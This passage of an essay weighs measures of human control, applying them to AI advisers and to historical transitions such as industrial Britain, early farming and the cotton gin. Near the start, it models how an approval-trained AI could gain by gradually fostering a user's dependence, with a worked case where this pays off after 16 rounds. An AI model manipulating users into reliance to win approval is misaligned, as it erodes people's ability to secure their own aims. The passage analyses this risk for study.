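POWER does not meet the first two requirements, because it averages over an assumed range of goals and rises when every available result gets better, even if the person has no choice between them. If every result were worth between 0.9 and 1, someone whose buttons all did the same thing would score 0.95, more than the guest with four working buttons. Empowerment meets the first two requirements but not the last, because we can't tell from a loss of one bit whether the person can still get what she wants.

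Oberman instead measures what a person can guarantee herself no matter what the AI advises. In his simplest example, she can do a hard task worth 1 to her or an easy one worth nothing. Left alone, she always does the hard task. If she follows the AI's advice 40 per cent of the time, she can guarantee herself an average of only 0.6, because the AI could recommend the easy task every time.

If a benevolent AI always recommended the hard task, she would get the full 1, but her guarantee would still be 0.6. Oberman writes that "kindness does not restore the guarantee", because she could not resist if the kindness stopped. This example illustrates the argument about sufferance with numbers. Her results would be as good as ever, so measuring results alone would not reveal that she had lost anything.

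Her reliance on the AI can also grow without any single piece of advice doing much harm. If each message that encourages dependence closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance, and her reliance never fades, ten messages take it from zero to 65 per cent. An AI trained to win approval may have an incentive to send such messages, because people who rely on it approve of its answers more readily. The AI loses some approval at first by encouraging dependence, so it gains overall only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, it never gains overall in conversations of 15 rounds but does in conversations of 16.

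Oberman's model is deliberately simple. It leaves out how people can learn from advice and make better plans of their own, so it may exaggerate the danger. It also leaves out the skills they lose through disuse and any change in what they want, including Winner's reverse adaptation, so it may also understate the danger. The model covers one person and one adviser, whereas a society contains people with conflicting goals. Nobody could calculate such a guarantee for the people of the 1830s, but a historian can still ask what they could have secured if their employers or rulers had turned against them.

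### Whether anyone ever controlled civilisation

Some critics think people cannot lose control of civilisation because they never had it. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the computer scientist Edward Lee argues that technology develops more like a species than a design. Engineers introduce variations, some of which spread, and nobody directs the overall result.

The economist Robin Hanson applies a similar idea to values in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024). He argues that cultures used to stay well adapted because there were many of them and the harmful ones tended to die out. The world now has fewer distinct cultures, which face less pressure from famine, war and disease and change their norms faster. Their norms can therefore drift in harmful directions without anyone choosing that. His main example is falling birth rates.

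Lee and Hanson are surely right that no person or committee planned the modern world. But control comes in degrees, and people have deliberately achieved some very large goals, such as eradicating smallpox and banning CFCs. The theorists Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can disturb a complex social system but never command it, and they recommend observing how such a system works and changing the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues similarly reply that someone who can reliably get results this way already has a useful kind of control.

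A critic could go further and argue that control is unnecessary if civilisation has done well without anyone steering it, but that depends on why it did well. Employers depended on workers, so those who drove all of theirs away went out of business, even if nobody was steering the economy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that economies and states served people because they depended on people in this way, then people had a great deal of influence without having overall control, and they could still lose that influence.

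Hanson's argument also gives little reason to expect societies to adapt. If norms are drifting in a harmful direction, people will need more ability to notice and correct the problem. He and Lee do show that "humanity was in control" is too vague to use as a baseline. A better test is whether a particular group's influence over a particular decision rose or fell.

### Who has control, and over whom

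Control is not always good. In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that people generally admire self-control but condemn control over other people, of which slavery is the extreme case. He argues that wanting complete control over robots becomes more troubling as they come to resemble human beings, even if only because of what that control would symbolise. But control over an AI that worked like an extension of its user might count as a kind of self-control.

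Chin and colleagues avoid part of this objection because their definition of control does not require domination. People are in control if they can reliably get what they care about, even if they cannot command every AI system that helps them. But by this definition, a dictator who sets brutal goals and achieves them is also in control. His government could meet all four requirements, and jailing everyone who disagreed might make them easier to meet.

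When one group gains control, another often loses it. Chin and colleagues observe that a union gives drivers more ways to respond to their employer, and that managers may therefore see it as a threat to the company's goals. A new machine that lets a factory owner set the pace of work increases his control and reduces that of his workers, a shift that would be hidden if the two were added together.

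A better measure is therefore how much people affected by a transition can direct their own lives and share in decisions that affect everyone. This measure excludes the dictator's power over his subjects and counts their lack of power as a failure. It overlaps with political inclusion but also covers decisions that no government makes, such as when to start work or whether to leave a job.

### What the historical record can show

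If human control means only that humans rather than machines make the decisions, every past technological transition meets this standard. Steam engines and power looms shifted power to owners, officials and generals, but people still set factories' goals and decided whether to go to war. Even twentieth-century computers mostly followed rules that people had written.

A perfect record may sound reassuring, but it contains no failures to learn from. There are at least two explanations for it. Perhaps people stayed in charge because societies are good at adapting to technology, or perhaps they stayed in charge because no machine was capable of replacing them. Both explanations predict the same record. If someone thought them equally likely before looking at history, the probability that adaptation was the reason would afterwards be:

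(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The record has not changed it, and a hundred more transitions of the same kind would not either. Similarly, a town cannot tell whether its flood barrier works if the river has never reached it.

Markets and bureaucracies can produce results that none of the people in them want, so they might count as failures of human control. Winner's large technical systems are the closest historical cases to a loss of control to technology itself. But they all ran on human labour, and clerks could resign, soldiers could refuse orders and workers could strike. These cases show how people can lose control of systems that depend on their work, but not what happens when an institution can run without them.

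If control means that the people affected by a technology direct their own lives, many transitions fail. Industrial powers conquered other countries, planters enslaved workers to grow cotton for the mills, and many craftsmen lost the freedom to set their own hours. Other groups gained control, sometimes in the same country and the same decade. Historians can compare these cases to study how people lost control and how some won it back.

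"Human control" can mean that machines have not taken over or that ordinary people control their own lives, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Machines have never taken over, but ordinary people's record of keeping control of their lives is much more mixed. A claim that they will keep control in an age of AI therefore needs evidence about ordinary people.

The groups that lost control also lost it to other people, who usually still needed their work, taxes or military service. Some won part of it back by threatening to withhold these. Their success is good evidence that people can regain control when those who hold it still need them, but much weaker evidence about a society in which AI could do the work instead.

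Historians cannot quantify this kind of control, but the four requirements set out by Chin and colleagues suggest what to look for. Historians can ask whether a group could meet and agree on its aims, whether its members knew what was happening to them, whether they had the money, skills or numbers to act, and whether the officials who claimed to act for them did so. The answers are easiest to find where people left petitions, union records and evidence to official inquiries. All of these survive from early industrial Britain, alongside estimates of output, wages, health and voting rights.

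## Britain from 1760 to 1850, judged by each measure

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and historians know more about its workers than about those in any earlier transition. Between 1760 and 1850, inventors mechanised spinning and then weaving, ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, and steam engines spread from mines to mills and railways. Before the period ended, people were already arguing about whether workers had gained. Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a Manchester cotton mill, claimed in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) that industrialists had grown rich while most workers lived in misery. Historians still disagree about when workers' lives improved. Pessimists find little improvement before the mid-nineteenth century, while optimists date it from about 1815 or earlier.

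### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen made the best-known version of the pessimists' case in *Engels' Pause* (2009), which gave a name to the decades when wages lagged behind output. Economists usually say that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860.

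Allen thought the pause was part of how the economy grew. New machines made capital more profitable, and owners saved and invested much of their profit, but it took them decades to build enough mills and machines to raise wages. If he is right, low wages early on helped fund the investment that later raised them. This resembles the exchange of early losses for later gains that Cowen defends, although nobody asked the workers whether they accepted it.

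Better data have made the pause look much smaller. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, kept Allen's series for workers' earnings but compared it with newer estimates of national output. He also found that the method behind the 46 per cent figure should have given 39 per cent. He sets 1770 at 100 and calculates real earnings in two ways, using either the prices of things workers bought or the prices of everything Britain produced.

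| Year | Output per worker | Earnings, at prices of what workers bought | Earnings, at prices of what Britain produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker grew 1.6 times as much as workers' buying power. The usual figures, a 46 per cent rise in output per worker and a 12 per cent rise in buying power, imply that it grew nearly four times as much. By 1850 the gap had almost closed, but this came too late to help someone who worked from 1790 to 1830, when buying power rose by less than 5 per cent.

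The two versions of earnings differ because Britain's cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their pay on other things. Suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 2 shillings each, and earns 10 of the 20 shillings. A new machine lets her make 20 yards, but the price falls to 1 shilling. Her employer still takes in 20 shillings and pays her the same half share. Her pay now buys twice as much cloth but no more bread. Most of the benefit goes to the buyers of the cloth, and many buyers of British cloth lived abroad. In 1840 a given quantity of British exports bought little more than half as many imports as it had in 1801.

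Historians should calculate the labour share using the prices of what Britain produced. Crafts argues that Allen's estimates show a fall because he had to use the prices of what workers bought. With the right prices, the labour share dipped from 61 per cent in 1770 to 56 per cent in 1800, then recovered to 60 per cent by 1860. Profits rose from 17 to 31 per cent of national income, but Crafts calls this a redistribution between old and new rich, because it came at the expense of landlords, whose rents fell from 22 to under 9 per cent.

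His revision answers Engels' charge that employers took a growing share at the workers' expense, but it does not show that workers lived much better. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants each worker supported and the costs of living in towns, and found that a typical working-class family was less than 15 per cent better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s. The series that Crafts uses, which lacks these adjustments, rises by about 42 per cent between 1780 and 1850. Feinstein's figure is the better guide to how families lived, because the same wage leaves less for each person when it supports more children.

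Consumption is a useful check because it does not depend on wage records. In *Is There Still Life in the Pessimist Case?*, Mokyr estimated how living standards were related to consumption of a few common goods between 1855 and 1900, then used that relationship to estimate living standards back to 1790. He was testing the claim that workers' lives improved markedly and continuously from 1815, and his results favour the pessimists, who dispute it.

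### Annual earnings and population growth

Most wage series start from a day's pay, so historians have to guess how many days a year people worked. In *Unreal Wages?* (2019), Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf avoided this by using the pay of men hired by the year, and estimated that real earnings rose by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Gregory Clark, using day wages and a different price index, gets 46.5 per cent. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series to Feinstein's, so the size of the increase remains in dispute.

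Crafts and Mills (2020) explain in *The Race Between Population and Technology* that, in Humphries and Weisdorf's series, people worked more days a year from the late sixteenth century to the early nineteenth, so their annual earnings grew even while day wages stagnated. The Economic History Society's *Family standards of living in England over the very long run* also reports that ordinary families' lives gradually improved in the centuries before industrialisation. If so, some of the growth in earnings after 1760 may have continued an older trend.

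Higher annual earnings are also less of a gain if people work longer to earn them. A labourer on the same daily pay who works 300 days a year instead of 250 earns 20 per cent more but loses 50 days of rest. Whether he is better off depends on why he works more. He may want to buy tea and printed cotton, or he may have no other way to pay the rent.

Crafts and Mills attribute slow wage growth mainly to population growth, which tends to lower wages because more workers compete for jobs and land. Better technology tends to raise wages. They estimate that England's population could grow by 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 without reducing real wages, and by 1.5 per cent a year afterwards. Actual growth peaked at about 1.5 per cent at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, so better technology only just offset the effect of population growth on wages.

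Crafts and Mills then use their model to estimate how real wages would have changed under other conditions. Without the late eighteenth-century surge in population, wages would have grown by 1.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840, and almost doubled. They actually grew by 0.15 per cent a year, or about 9 per cent in sixty years. With the surge but the old limit of 0.4 per cent, wages would have fallen to 12 per cent of their 1780 level. Crafts and Mills don't consider that realistic, since people would have died or stopped having children long before, but it illustrates how much pressure the economy was under. Their model leaves out any effect of population on invention.

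By this account, the slow rise in wages was an achievement, because wages would have collapsed in an earlier English economy. That is a good reason not to blame machines for all of workers' disappointment. But whether population growth was an outside pressure depends on its causes. Crafts and Mills point to earlier marriage and fewer deaths from epidemics. Smallpox vaccination had little to do with factories. Earlier marriage may have had more to do with factories, if young people could live on wages instead of waiting to inherit a farm or workshop. In that case, part of the pressure on wages came from the transition itself.

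Averages also hide large regional differences. Wages grew significantly in the north of England but stagnated in the south, and London builders gained almost nothing. The transition had barely reached many of these workers, since textiles, metals and machine-making provided only 13 per cent of jobs even in 1851. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and had its greatest effect in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, almost a hundred years after James Watt's 1769 patent. Living standards in 1830 are therefore a poor measure of how well Britain had adapted to steam, because they mostly reflected other factors.

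### Life expectancy, towns and heights

Health improved while wages were weak, then stopped improving as wages picked up. *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2022) reports that English life expectancy at birth rose by five years between 1760 and 1800 and then stagnated until 1850.

A flat national average for life expectancy could have hidden improvement in both town and country. Suppose a fifth of the population lives in towns, where life expectancy is 30, and the rest live in the country, where it is 42. The average is about 40. If life expectancy rises to 33 in towns and 44 in the country, but half the population now lives in towns, the average falls to 38.5. It falls because many people have moved to towns, where life expectancy is still lower than in the country.

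English cities seem to have become more dangerous to live in. In *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998), Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated life expectancy in the largest provincial cities at about 35 years in the 1820s and 29 in the 1830s. It did not clearly exceed its 1820s level until the 1870s. Urban wages were rising for much of this time, so Szreter and Mooney concluded that money wages were a poor measure of workers' welfare. Families could earn more in Manchester than in a village, but they could not individually buy sanitation such as sewers.

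The demographer Romola Davenport disputes this explanation in *Urbanization and Mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (2020). She agrees that death rates rose in the 1830s, but finds that they rose in many kinds of places, including rural areas and towns with little industry. The increase was greatest among children aged one to four, and coincided with a deadlier period of scarlet fever that lasted until about 1870. If the infection had become more dangerous for biological reasons, the extra deaths are not evidence that Britain adapted badly to industry, although crowding may have helped the disease spread.

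Even if Davenport is right about the rise, towns had always been deadlier than the country, and industry drew millions into them. In about 1841, life expectancy was roughly 26 years in Liverpool and 45 in Surrey. Parliament did not pass a general Public Health Act until 1848, and many towns took decades longer to build proper sewers. That delay counts against Britain whichever disease caused the rise.

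Heights are more disputed than deaths. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used military records in *Height, Health and History* (1990), and found that the average height of British men rose with birth year until about the 1820s, then fell for several decades. John Komlos reanalysed much of the same evidence and found that the decline began in the eighteenth century. They disagreed chiefly about how to allow for the short men the army rejected.

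Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz object to both readings. In *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (2017), they argue that because Britain's soldiers were volunteers, better civilian jobs could have drawn taller men away from the army and left shorter recruits. This would not explain why Stephen Nicholas and Richard Steckel also found falling heights among English convicts born after about 1780 and transported to Australia, but the kind of person who turned to crime may have changed too. The height records are consistent with poor nutrition and disease, but they do not settle the dispute.

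### One index for wages, health, hours and inequality

Wages and life expectancy moved in different directions, so some economists have tried to measure them together. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, combined real wages, life expectancy at birth, annual working time and income inequality into one index for English workers. They derived the weights from the economic theory of utility, meaning how well off a person is by her own preferences, instead of choosing a percentage for each component.

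Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez (2021), in *Growth or stagnation?*, set out a simpler version of the method in a study of the Spanish industrial town of Alcoy. It leaves out working time:

Utility = e × (u + log c − σ²/2)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption and σ² measures how unequally people share it. The constant u sets how much a year of life is worth compared with extra consumption. Life expectancy multiplies everything else because a person enjoys a standard of living for as long as she lives. The logarithm means that doubling consumption adds as much to a poor person's well-being as to a rich person's. Inequality reduces utility because someone who doesn't know what position she will have in society risks ending up near the bottom. The English index adds a term for leisure, so longer working hours lower the score.

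The result is easier to understand as an amount of consumption. Suppose life expectancy rises from 35 to 40 and nothing else changes. This improvement is worth as much as a 33 per cent rise in consumption if the bracketed part of the formula equals 2, but only a 15 per cent rise if it equals 1. Theory provides the form of the index but not the value of u, which economists usually choose using evidence about how much people will pay to avoid a risk of death. Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez acknowledge that large changes in such choices affect their results.

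For England, Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong find that welfare fell by about 0.3 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800. Real wages also fell by almost 0.3 per cent a year in the series they use. Five extra years of life more than made up for the lower wages, but longer working hours and rising income inequality outweighed the difference. Over the period as a whole, annual working time rose from about 2,500 to 3,200 hours, or more than 13 extra hours a week.

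After 1800, welfare rose by almost 0.7 per cent a year. Wages grew, and working hours and inequality stopped rising, but health stopped improving. By 1850 welfare was 22 per cent higher than in 1760, and better health had contributed more to the increase than higher wages had. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong consider this gain too small to support the optimists.

GDP per head shows a larger improvement between 1760 and 1850 than the welfare index does. It rose slightly before 1800, while the index fell. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong report that GDP per head overstates the improvement over the whole period by about 20 per cent, which would put its growth at 26 or 27 per cent. But a commentary by the US think tank AIER says that GDP per head grew by 32 per cent between 1800 and 1850 alone, while welfare grew by 39 per cent. The welfare figures are consistent, since a fall of 0.3 per cent a year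 before 1800 followed by a rise of 39 per cent leaves a gain of about 22 per cent. The GDP figures are not, because a slight rise followed by growth of 32 per cent comes to more than 26 or 27 per cent, so the size of the gap between the two measures is uncertain. Measured from 1800 instead of 1760, GDP per head shows less improvement than the index.

Earlier composite measures gave a more favourable picture. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, shows improvement before 1800 because it leaves out working hours and inequality. Gallardo-Albarrán's own *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* (2016) found that real wages usually understate the gains, and that almost all of the early improvement came from health. Another index, covering 1780 to 1850, shows that well-being stagnated in the 1840s as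 health declined, according to a summary on the Economic History Society website.

The verdict on 1800 therefore depends heavily on whether we include hours and inequality. There is a good case for including hours, since a rise in pay is not a pure gain if it takes thirteen more hours of work a week. Including inequality is harder to justify. *AIER* questions combining it with wages that already describe the poorest people, since this may count the same disadvantage twice.

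The result also depends on whose health is included. In Alcoy, replacing life expectancy at birth with life expectancy at 15 more than halves the measured gain in welfare between 1860 and 1910, because so much of the improvement came from children surviving. The English index leaves out education, pollution, the discipline of factory work and political rights.

### The right to vote and to organise

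Very few British people could influence the laws under which they industrialised. Before 1832, about 4 per cent of adults in the United Kingdom could vote in parliamentary elections. Manchester had well over 100,000 people but no member of Parliament of its own, while Old Sarum, an uninhabited hill, had two.

The 1832 Reform Act abolished many such seats, gave members to the industrial towns and extended the vote to most middle-class male householders. This raised the electorate to about 7 per cent of adults. The Act also specified for the first time that new voters had to be male. In a few towns, such as Preston, nearly all men had previously been able to vote, and the Act eventually reduced the number of workers who could. The Act of 1867 gave the vote to many urban workers, raising the electorate to about 16 per cent of adults. The Act of 1884 extended it to similar men in the countryside,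 raising the electorate to about 28 per cent. After 1884, about four in ten men and all women were still excluded.

Voters also had little freedom to oppose the powerful until Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872. Before that they declared their choice in public, where a landlord or employer could hear it.

Workers had trouble organising outside Parliament too. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime to join with others to seek higher wages or shorter hours, and magistrates could jail offenders for up to three months. The Acts also covered employers' associations, but the authorities rarely prosecuted employers. Parliament repealed the Acts in 1824, then restricted strikers again in 1825 after a wave of disputes. Unions remained legal, but in 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation to Australia for swearing an oath when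 they formed one.

Britain did badly on inclusion while factories were spreading. In 1839, 1842 and 1848 the Chartists, a mass movement for democratic reform, petitioned Parliament for votes for all men. They claimed more than three million signatures for the 1842 petition, several times the number of voters, but the Commons refused to hear the petitioners. Most of the extension of the vote came after 1850, too late to affect how the country distributed the early gains from industry.

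There is evidence that protest helped bring about the first reform. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied the Captain Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks. Places closer to the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831, which supports the theory that fear of revolution persuades elites to share power. But the 1832 Act did not give the labourers the vote, and most did not get it until 1884.

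### Parliament, the Crown and the Poor Law

Judged by institutional survival, Britain was one of the most successful countries in the world. Parliament and the monarchy survived the whole period without a revolution, even in 1848, when uprisings broke out across much of Europe.

The Crown survived partly by losing power. In 1834 William IV dismissed a government that had a majority in the Commons, but his preferred minister could not win a majority at the next election. No monarch has dismissed a government since. Parliament kept its functions, though the people it represented changed.

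Parliament also corrected some of its earlier failures, as Huntington would expect of a lasting institution. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and provided inspectors to enforce the rule. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept bread expensive, and in 1847 it limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day. These reforms came half a century or more after the first large mills, too late to help children who started work in 1790.

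The old Poor Law did not survive. Since 1601, every parish in England and Wales had been responsible for its own poor, and by the early nineteenth century many parishes topped up low wages. A royal commission blamed the system for encouraging idleness and low wages. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 then grouped parishes into unions and aimed to limit help for able-bodied people to workhouses, where conditions were deliberately worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. In *The Myth of the Old Poor Law* (1963), the economist Mark Blaug argued that parishes had been responding to low wages and seasonal unemployment, not causing them.

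This was a failure if judged only by survival, though the reformers would have called it adaptation. For the poor, it mattered more that Parliament replaced a form of insurance with a harsher one during severe economic change, and that few of the people who depended on it could vote.

The same Parliament governed Ireland, where about a million people died in the famine that began in 1845. The potato disease that caused the crop failures was unrelated to steam or cotton, but the famine shows that a state's institutions can remain intact while a large part of its population starves.

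### The handloom weavers

Cotton handloom weavers gained from industrialisation before it ruined them. When machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, clothmakers needed more people to weave it by hand. According to figures Crafts collects from earlier studies, the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. By 1830 it was back to 75, although prices were higher than in 1770. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

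Many of the weavers had worked at home, choosing when to start and how hard to work. They valued that independence, and many resisted factory work even when it paid better. Their loss was therefore larger than the fall in their pay, and neither output nor average wages would measure the lost independence.

Judged by the questions at the end of the last section, the handloom weavers lost control of their future. They agreed on an aim, a legal minimum wage, and repeatedly petitioned Parliament for it. They knew what was happening to them but had few ways to respond. The Commons rejected a minimum wage in 1808, and strikes that year did not change the decision. In 1826 crowds in Lancashire destroyed about a thousand power looms, and soldiers shot several of the rioters. A parliamentary committee took the weavers' side in 1835, but the Commons again refused to act.

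Historians disagree about how far the power loom was to blame. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, by which time weavers' pay had already fallen a long way. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson argued that employers drove down pay before the machines came, in a crowded trade that had lost its old legal and customary protections. In *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), Duncan Bythell replied that weaving was easy to learn and often part-time work, that Parliament could have done little to save it, and that most weavers found other jobs sooner than Thompson supposed.

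Thompson's point about timing is hard to dismiss. If pay collapsed before the machines arrived, weavers who could organise and vote might have softened the fall for a while. But cheap cloth from the power looms would probably have ended the trade anyway, so Bythell is likely right that no wage law could have preserved it for long. A society that gave weavers more control might have offered them pensions, retraining or a slower change, none of which Britain's weavers could secure.

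Other groups gained. Mill owners acquired wealth, influence over hundreds of workers and, after 1832, seats in Parliament. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846.

Factory workers had less control over their day than weavers at home, and the law limited their freedom to leave. Until 1875, an employee who broke a contract by quitting could go to prison, while an employer who broke one faced only a civil claim. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman's *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) shows that after Parliament abolished these prosecutions, wages rose most in the counties where they had been most common. Another Act in 1875 made peaceful picketing legal. By 1900 unions had about two million members, and many workers had won shorter hours.

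### Verdicts at 1800, 1850 and 1900

By 1900 Britain had improved on almost every measure. Real wages had kept pace with output for half a century, and life expectancy had risen from about 41 years in 1850 to about 47, with most of the increase after 1870. Historians still disagree about whether food, sanitation or changes in the diseases themselves contributed most to this increase.

Each entry in the table compares the condition of working people, or of the named institution, with that in 1760. "Contested" means that good estimates or interpretations support different conclusions. The entries describe what changed, not how much of the change was due to industry. If Crafts and Mills are right about population, for example, wages in 1850 were far higher than they would have been without new technology.

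| Measure | 1800 | 1850 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
| Workers' real earnings | Contested | Better, but by how much is contested | Much better |
| Life expectancy | Better by about five years | Better, but no gain since 1800 | Much better |
| Adult height | Contested | Contested | Better |
| Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong's index | Worse (contested, because it depends on hours and inequality) | Better by 22 per cent | Not covered |
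| Political inclusion | Worse, because of the Combination Acts | Slightly better | Better, but most adults still could not vote |
| Survival of Parliament and Crown | Survived | Survived, with a weaker Crown | Survived |
| Survival of the old Poor Law | Survived | Replaced (whether this was a failure is contested) | Replaced |
| Working people's control over their lives | Contested | Worse for handloom weavers, contested for others | Better for most |

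## Farming, cotton, Soviet industry and Meiji Japan, judged by each measure

In Britain, output, wages, health and voting rights improved at different times, and some of them stagnated or got worse for decades. The measures also conflict for the spread of farming, the American cotton boom, Soviet industrialisation and Japan's modernisation after 1868, so the pattern is not peculiar to Britain, which industrialised first and had no other country's mistakes to learn from. These four cases were chosen because the measures conflict, so they can show how this happens but not how often. Estimating how often would require listing every major transition and judging them all.

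### Farming

People began to farm in the Fertile Crescent of south-west Asia about 12,000 years ago. Farmland feeds many more people per square kilometre than wild land does, so food output rose, and eventually population did too. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott cites an estimate that the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC and more than 100 million around AD 1. Growth therefore averaged about 0.004 per cent a year in the first five thousand years and 0.06 per cent in the next five thousand.

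Nobody can calculate output per head for prehistoric farmers. Since population grew along with the food supply, food per person probably changed little in the long run, as in the Malthusian kingdom with the better plough. Bones are the main evidence of whether farming improved typical lives.

According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, most studies since the 1980s have found that farmers were shorter than the foragers before them and had more signs of bone disease, though a few found no decline in height. In Europe, however, many early farmers descended from migrants, who may have been shorter for genetic reasons. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of genes from those of living conditions. They studied 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago, using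 each person's DNA and a height estimated from the bones. They calculated a polygenic score from the DNA by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants linked to height in modern Europeans. They then checked whether each person was taller or shorter than the score predicted.

The table shows their results for people from the Neolithic, the period when farming reached Europe. The p-value is the chance of finding a gap at least that large if no real gap existed.

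| Neolithic people compared with | Allowing for polygenic score | Allowing for ancestry as well |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier foragers | 3.8 cm shorter (p = 0.04) | 2.8 cm shorter (p = 0.12) |
| People of later periods | 2.2 cm shorter (p = 0.07) | 0.4 cm shorter (p = 0.74) |

The sample included only 23 foragers and 46 Neolithic people, and the polygenic scores explained just 8 per cent of the variation in height. Adjusting for ancestry makes both gaps smaller, and chance could easily explain the remaining differences. Marciniak and colleagues think this adjustment overcorrects, because it partly counts the same genetic influence twice, but they still advise caution.

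Other studies disagree about the size and timing of the change. *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence* (2025) analyses thigh bones and finds that the fall in height was modest and came mainly from changes in ancestry, and that the ability to digest milk offset some of it. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) examined 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and described impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* traces changes in growth and diet in the central Mediterranean over the millennia before and after farming arrived, so farming may not have started all of them.

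Researchers also disagree about how to read signs of disease in skeletons. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), James Wood and colleagues argued that skeletons with more of these signs can come from a healthier population. Suppose a fever infects 100 children in each of two villages. In Eastham, 80 die within days with unmarked bones, and 20 survive with marks. In Westham, 20 die and 80 survive with marks. Archaeologists who later dig up all 200 will find marks on 20 per cent of the Eastham skeletons and 80 per cent of the Westham ones, and may conclude that Westham was sicklier. Heights can mislead in the same way, because if a famine kills the smallest children, the survivors will be taller on average.

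Schwalenberg (2020) found what looks like a real instance of the paradox among prehistoric Native Americans in the lower Illinois River valley, where people with lesions on their shin bones tended to live longer than people without them. But the archaeologist Mark Nathan Cohen rejected the paradox as a general explanation. He maintained that illness did increase and lives got shorter with farming, and that growing cereals produced less food for the effort than hunting large animals had.

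Different signs of poor health can also give different dates for the recovery. Marciniak and colleagues looked for three signs of childhood stress in the skulls and teeth of the best-preserved skeletons. They found at least one sign in 14 of 18 Neolithic people and in 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, even though heights had recovered by then.

Early farmers in Europe were probably somewhat less healthy than foragers, but the evidence is too weak to establish by how much. Their numbers could still grow, because women in settled communities could have more children than women who had to carry them from camp to camp.

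Scott is more interested in what farming did to people's freedom. The first states appeared in Mesopotamia thousands of years after farming began there, so farming alone did not create them. Scott thinks grain made them possible. A tax collector could see wheat or barley in the field, knew when it would ripen, and could measure it and carry it away. A farmer who grew cassava could leave it underground until the collector had gone. Rulers who lived on grain also needed people to grow it, and Scott argues that they relied on war captives, forced labour and walls that kept subjects in as well as enemies out.

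Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested Scott's claim about grain in *The Origin of the State* (2022). They found that societies on land better suited to cereals than to roots and tubers tended to develop more hierarchy, while higher land productivity alone made little difference. This supports Scott's account of taxation. It is less certain how far early states depended on slaves, because their scribes listed people who received rations without always making clear who was free to leave.

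Institutional survival is a hard measure to apply to farming. Ancient DNA shows that newcomers largely replaced the foragers in parts of Europe, so many of the people who lived with the results of farming were not the foragers' descendants. If farmers prospered on land that foragers had lost, it makes little sense to say that the foragers' society adapted.

### The cotton gin

Most American cotton farmers away from the coast could grow only a variety whose fibres cling to the seeds, and a worker needed about a day to clean a pound of it by hand. The cotton gin that Eli Whitney patented in 1794 could clean about 50 pounds a day. American output rose from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860, when cotton made up more than half of the country's exports by value. Britain's mills got most of their cotton from the American South, so the cheap cloth Britain exported depended on this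 crop.

The gin saved labour in cleaning cotton but increased the demand for labour in planting and picking, which nobody could yet mechanise. Planters met that demand with enslaved workers. The enslaved population grew from about 0.7 million in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860, or 2.5 per cent a year, mostly through births, because Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808. Traders and migrating owners moved about a million people from the older slave states to the new cotton lands, separating many families.

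The gin was one of several causes of this growth. British mills provided the demand, the US government drove Native Americans off much of the land, and the enslaved population was already growing before 1794. But the gin made slavery profitable across a far larger area of the South at a time when several northern states had begun to abolish it.

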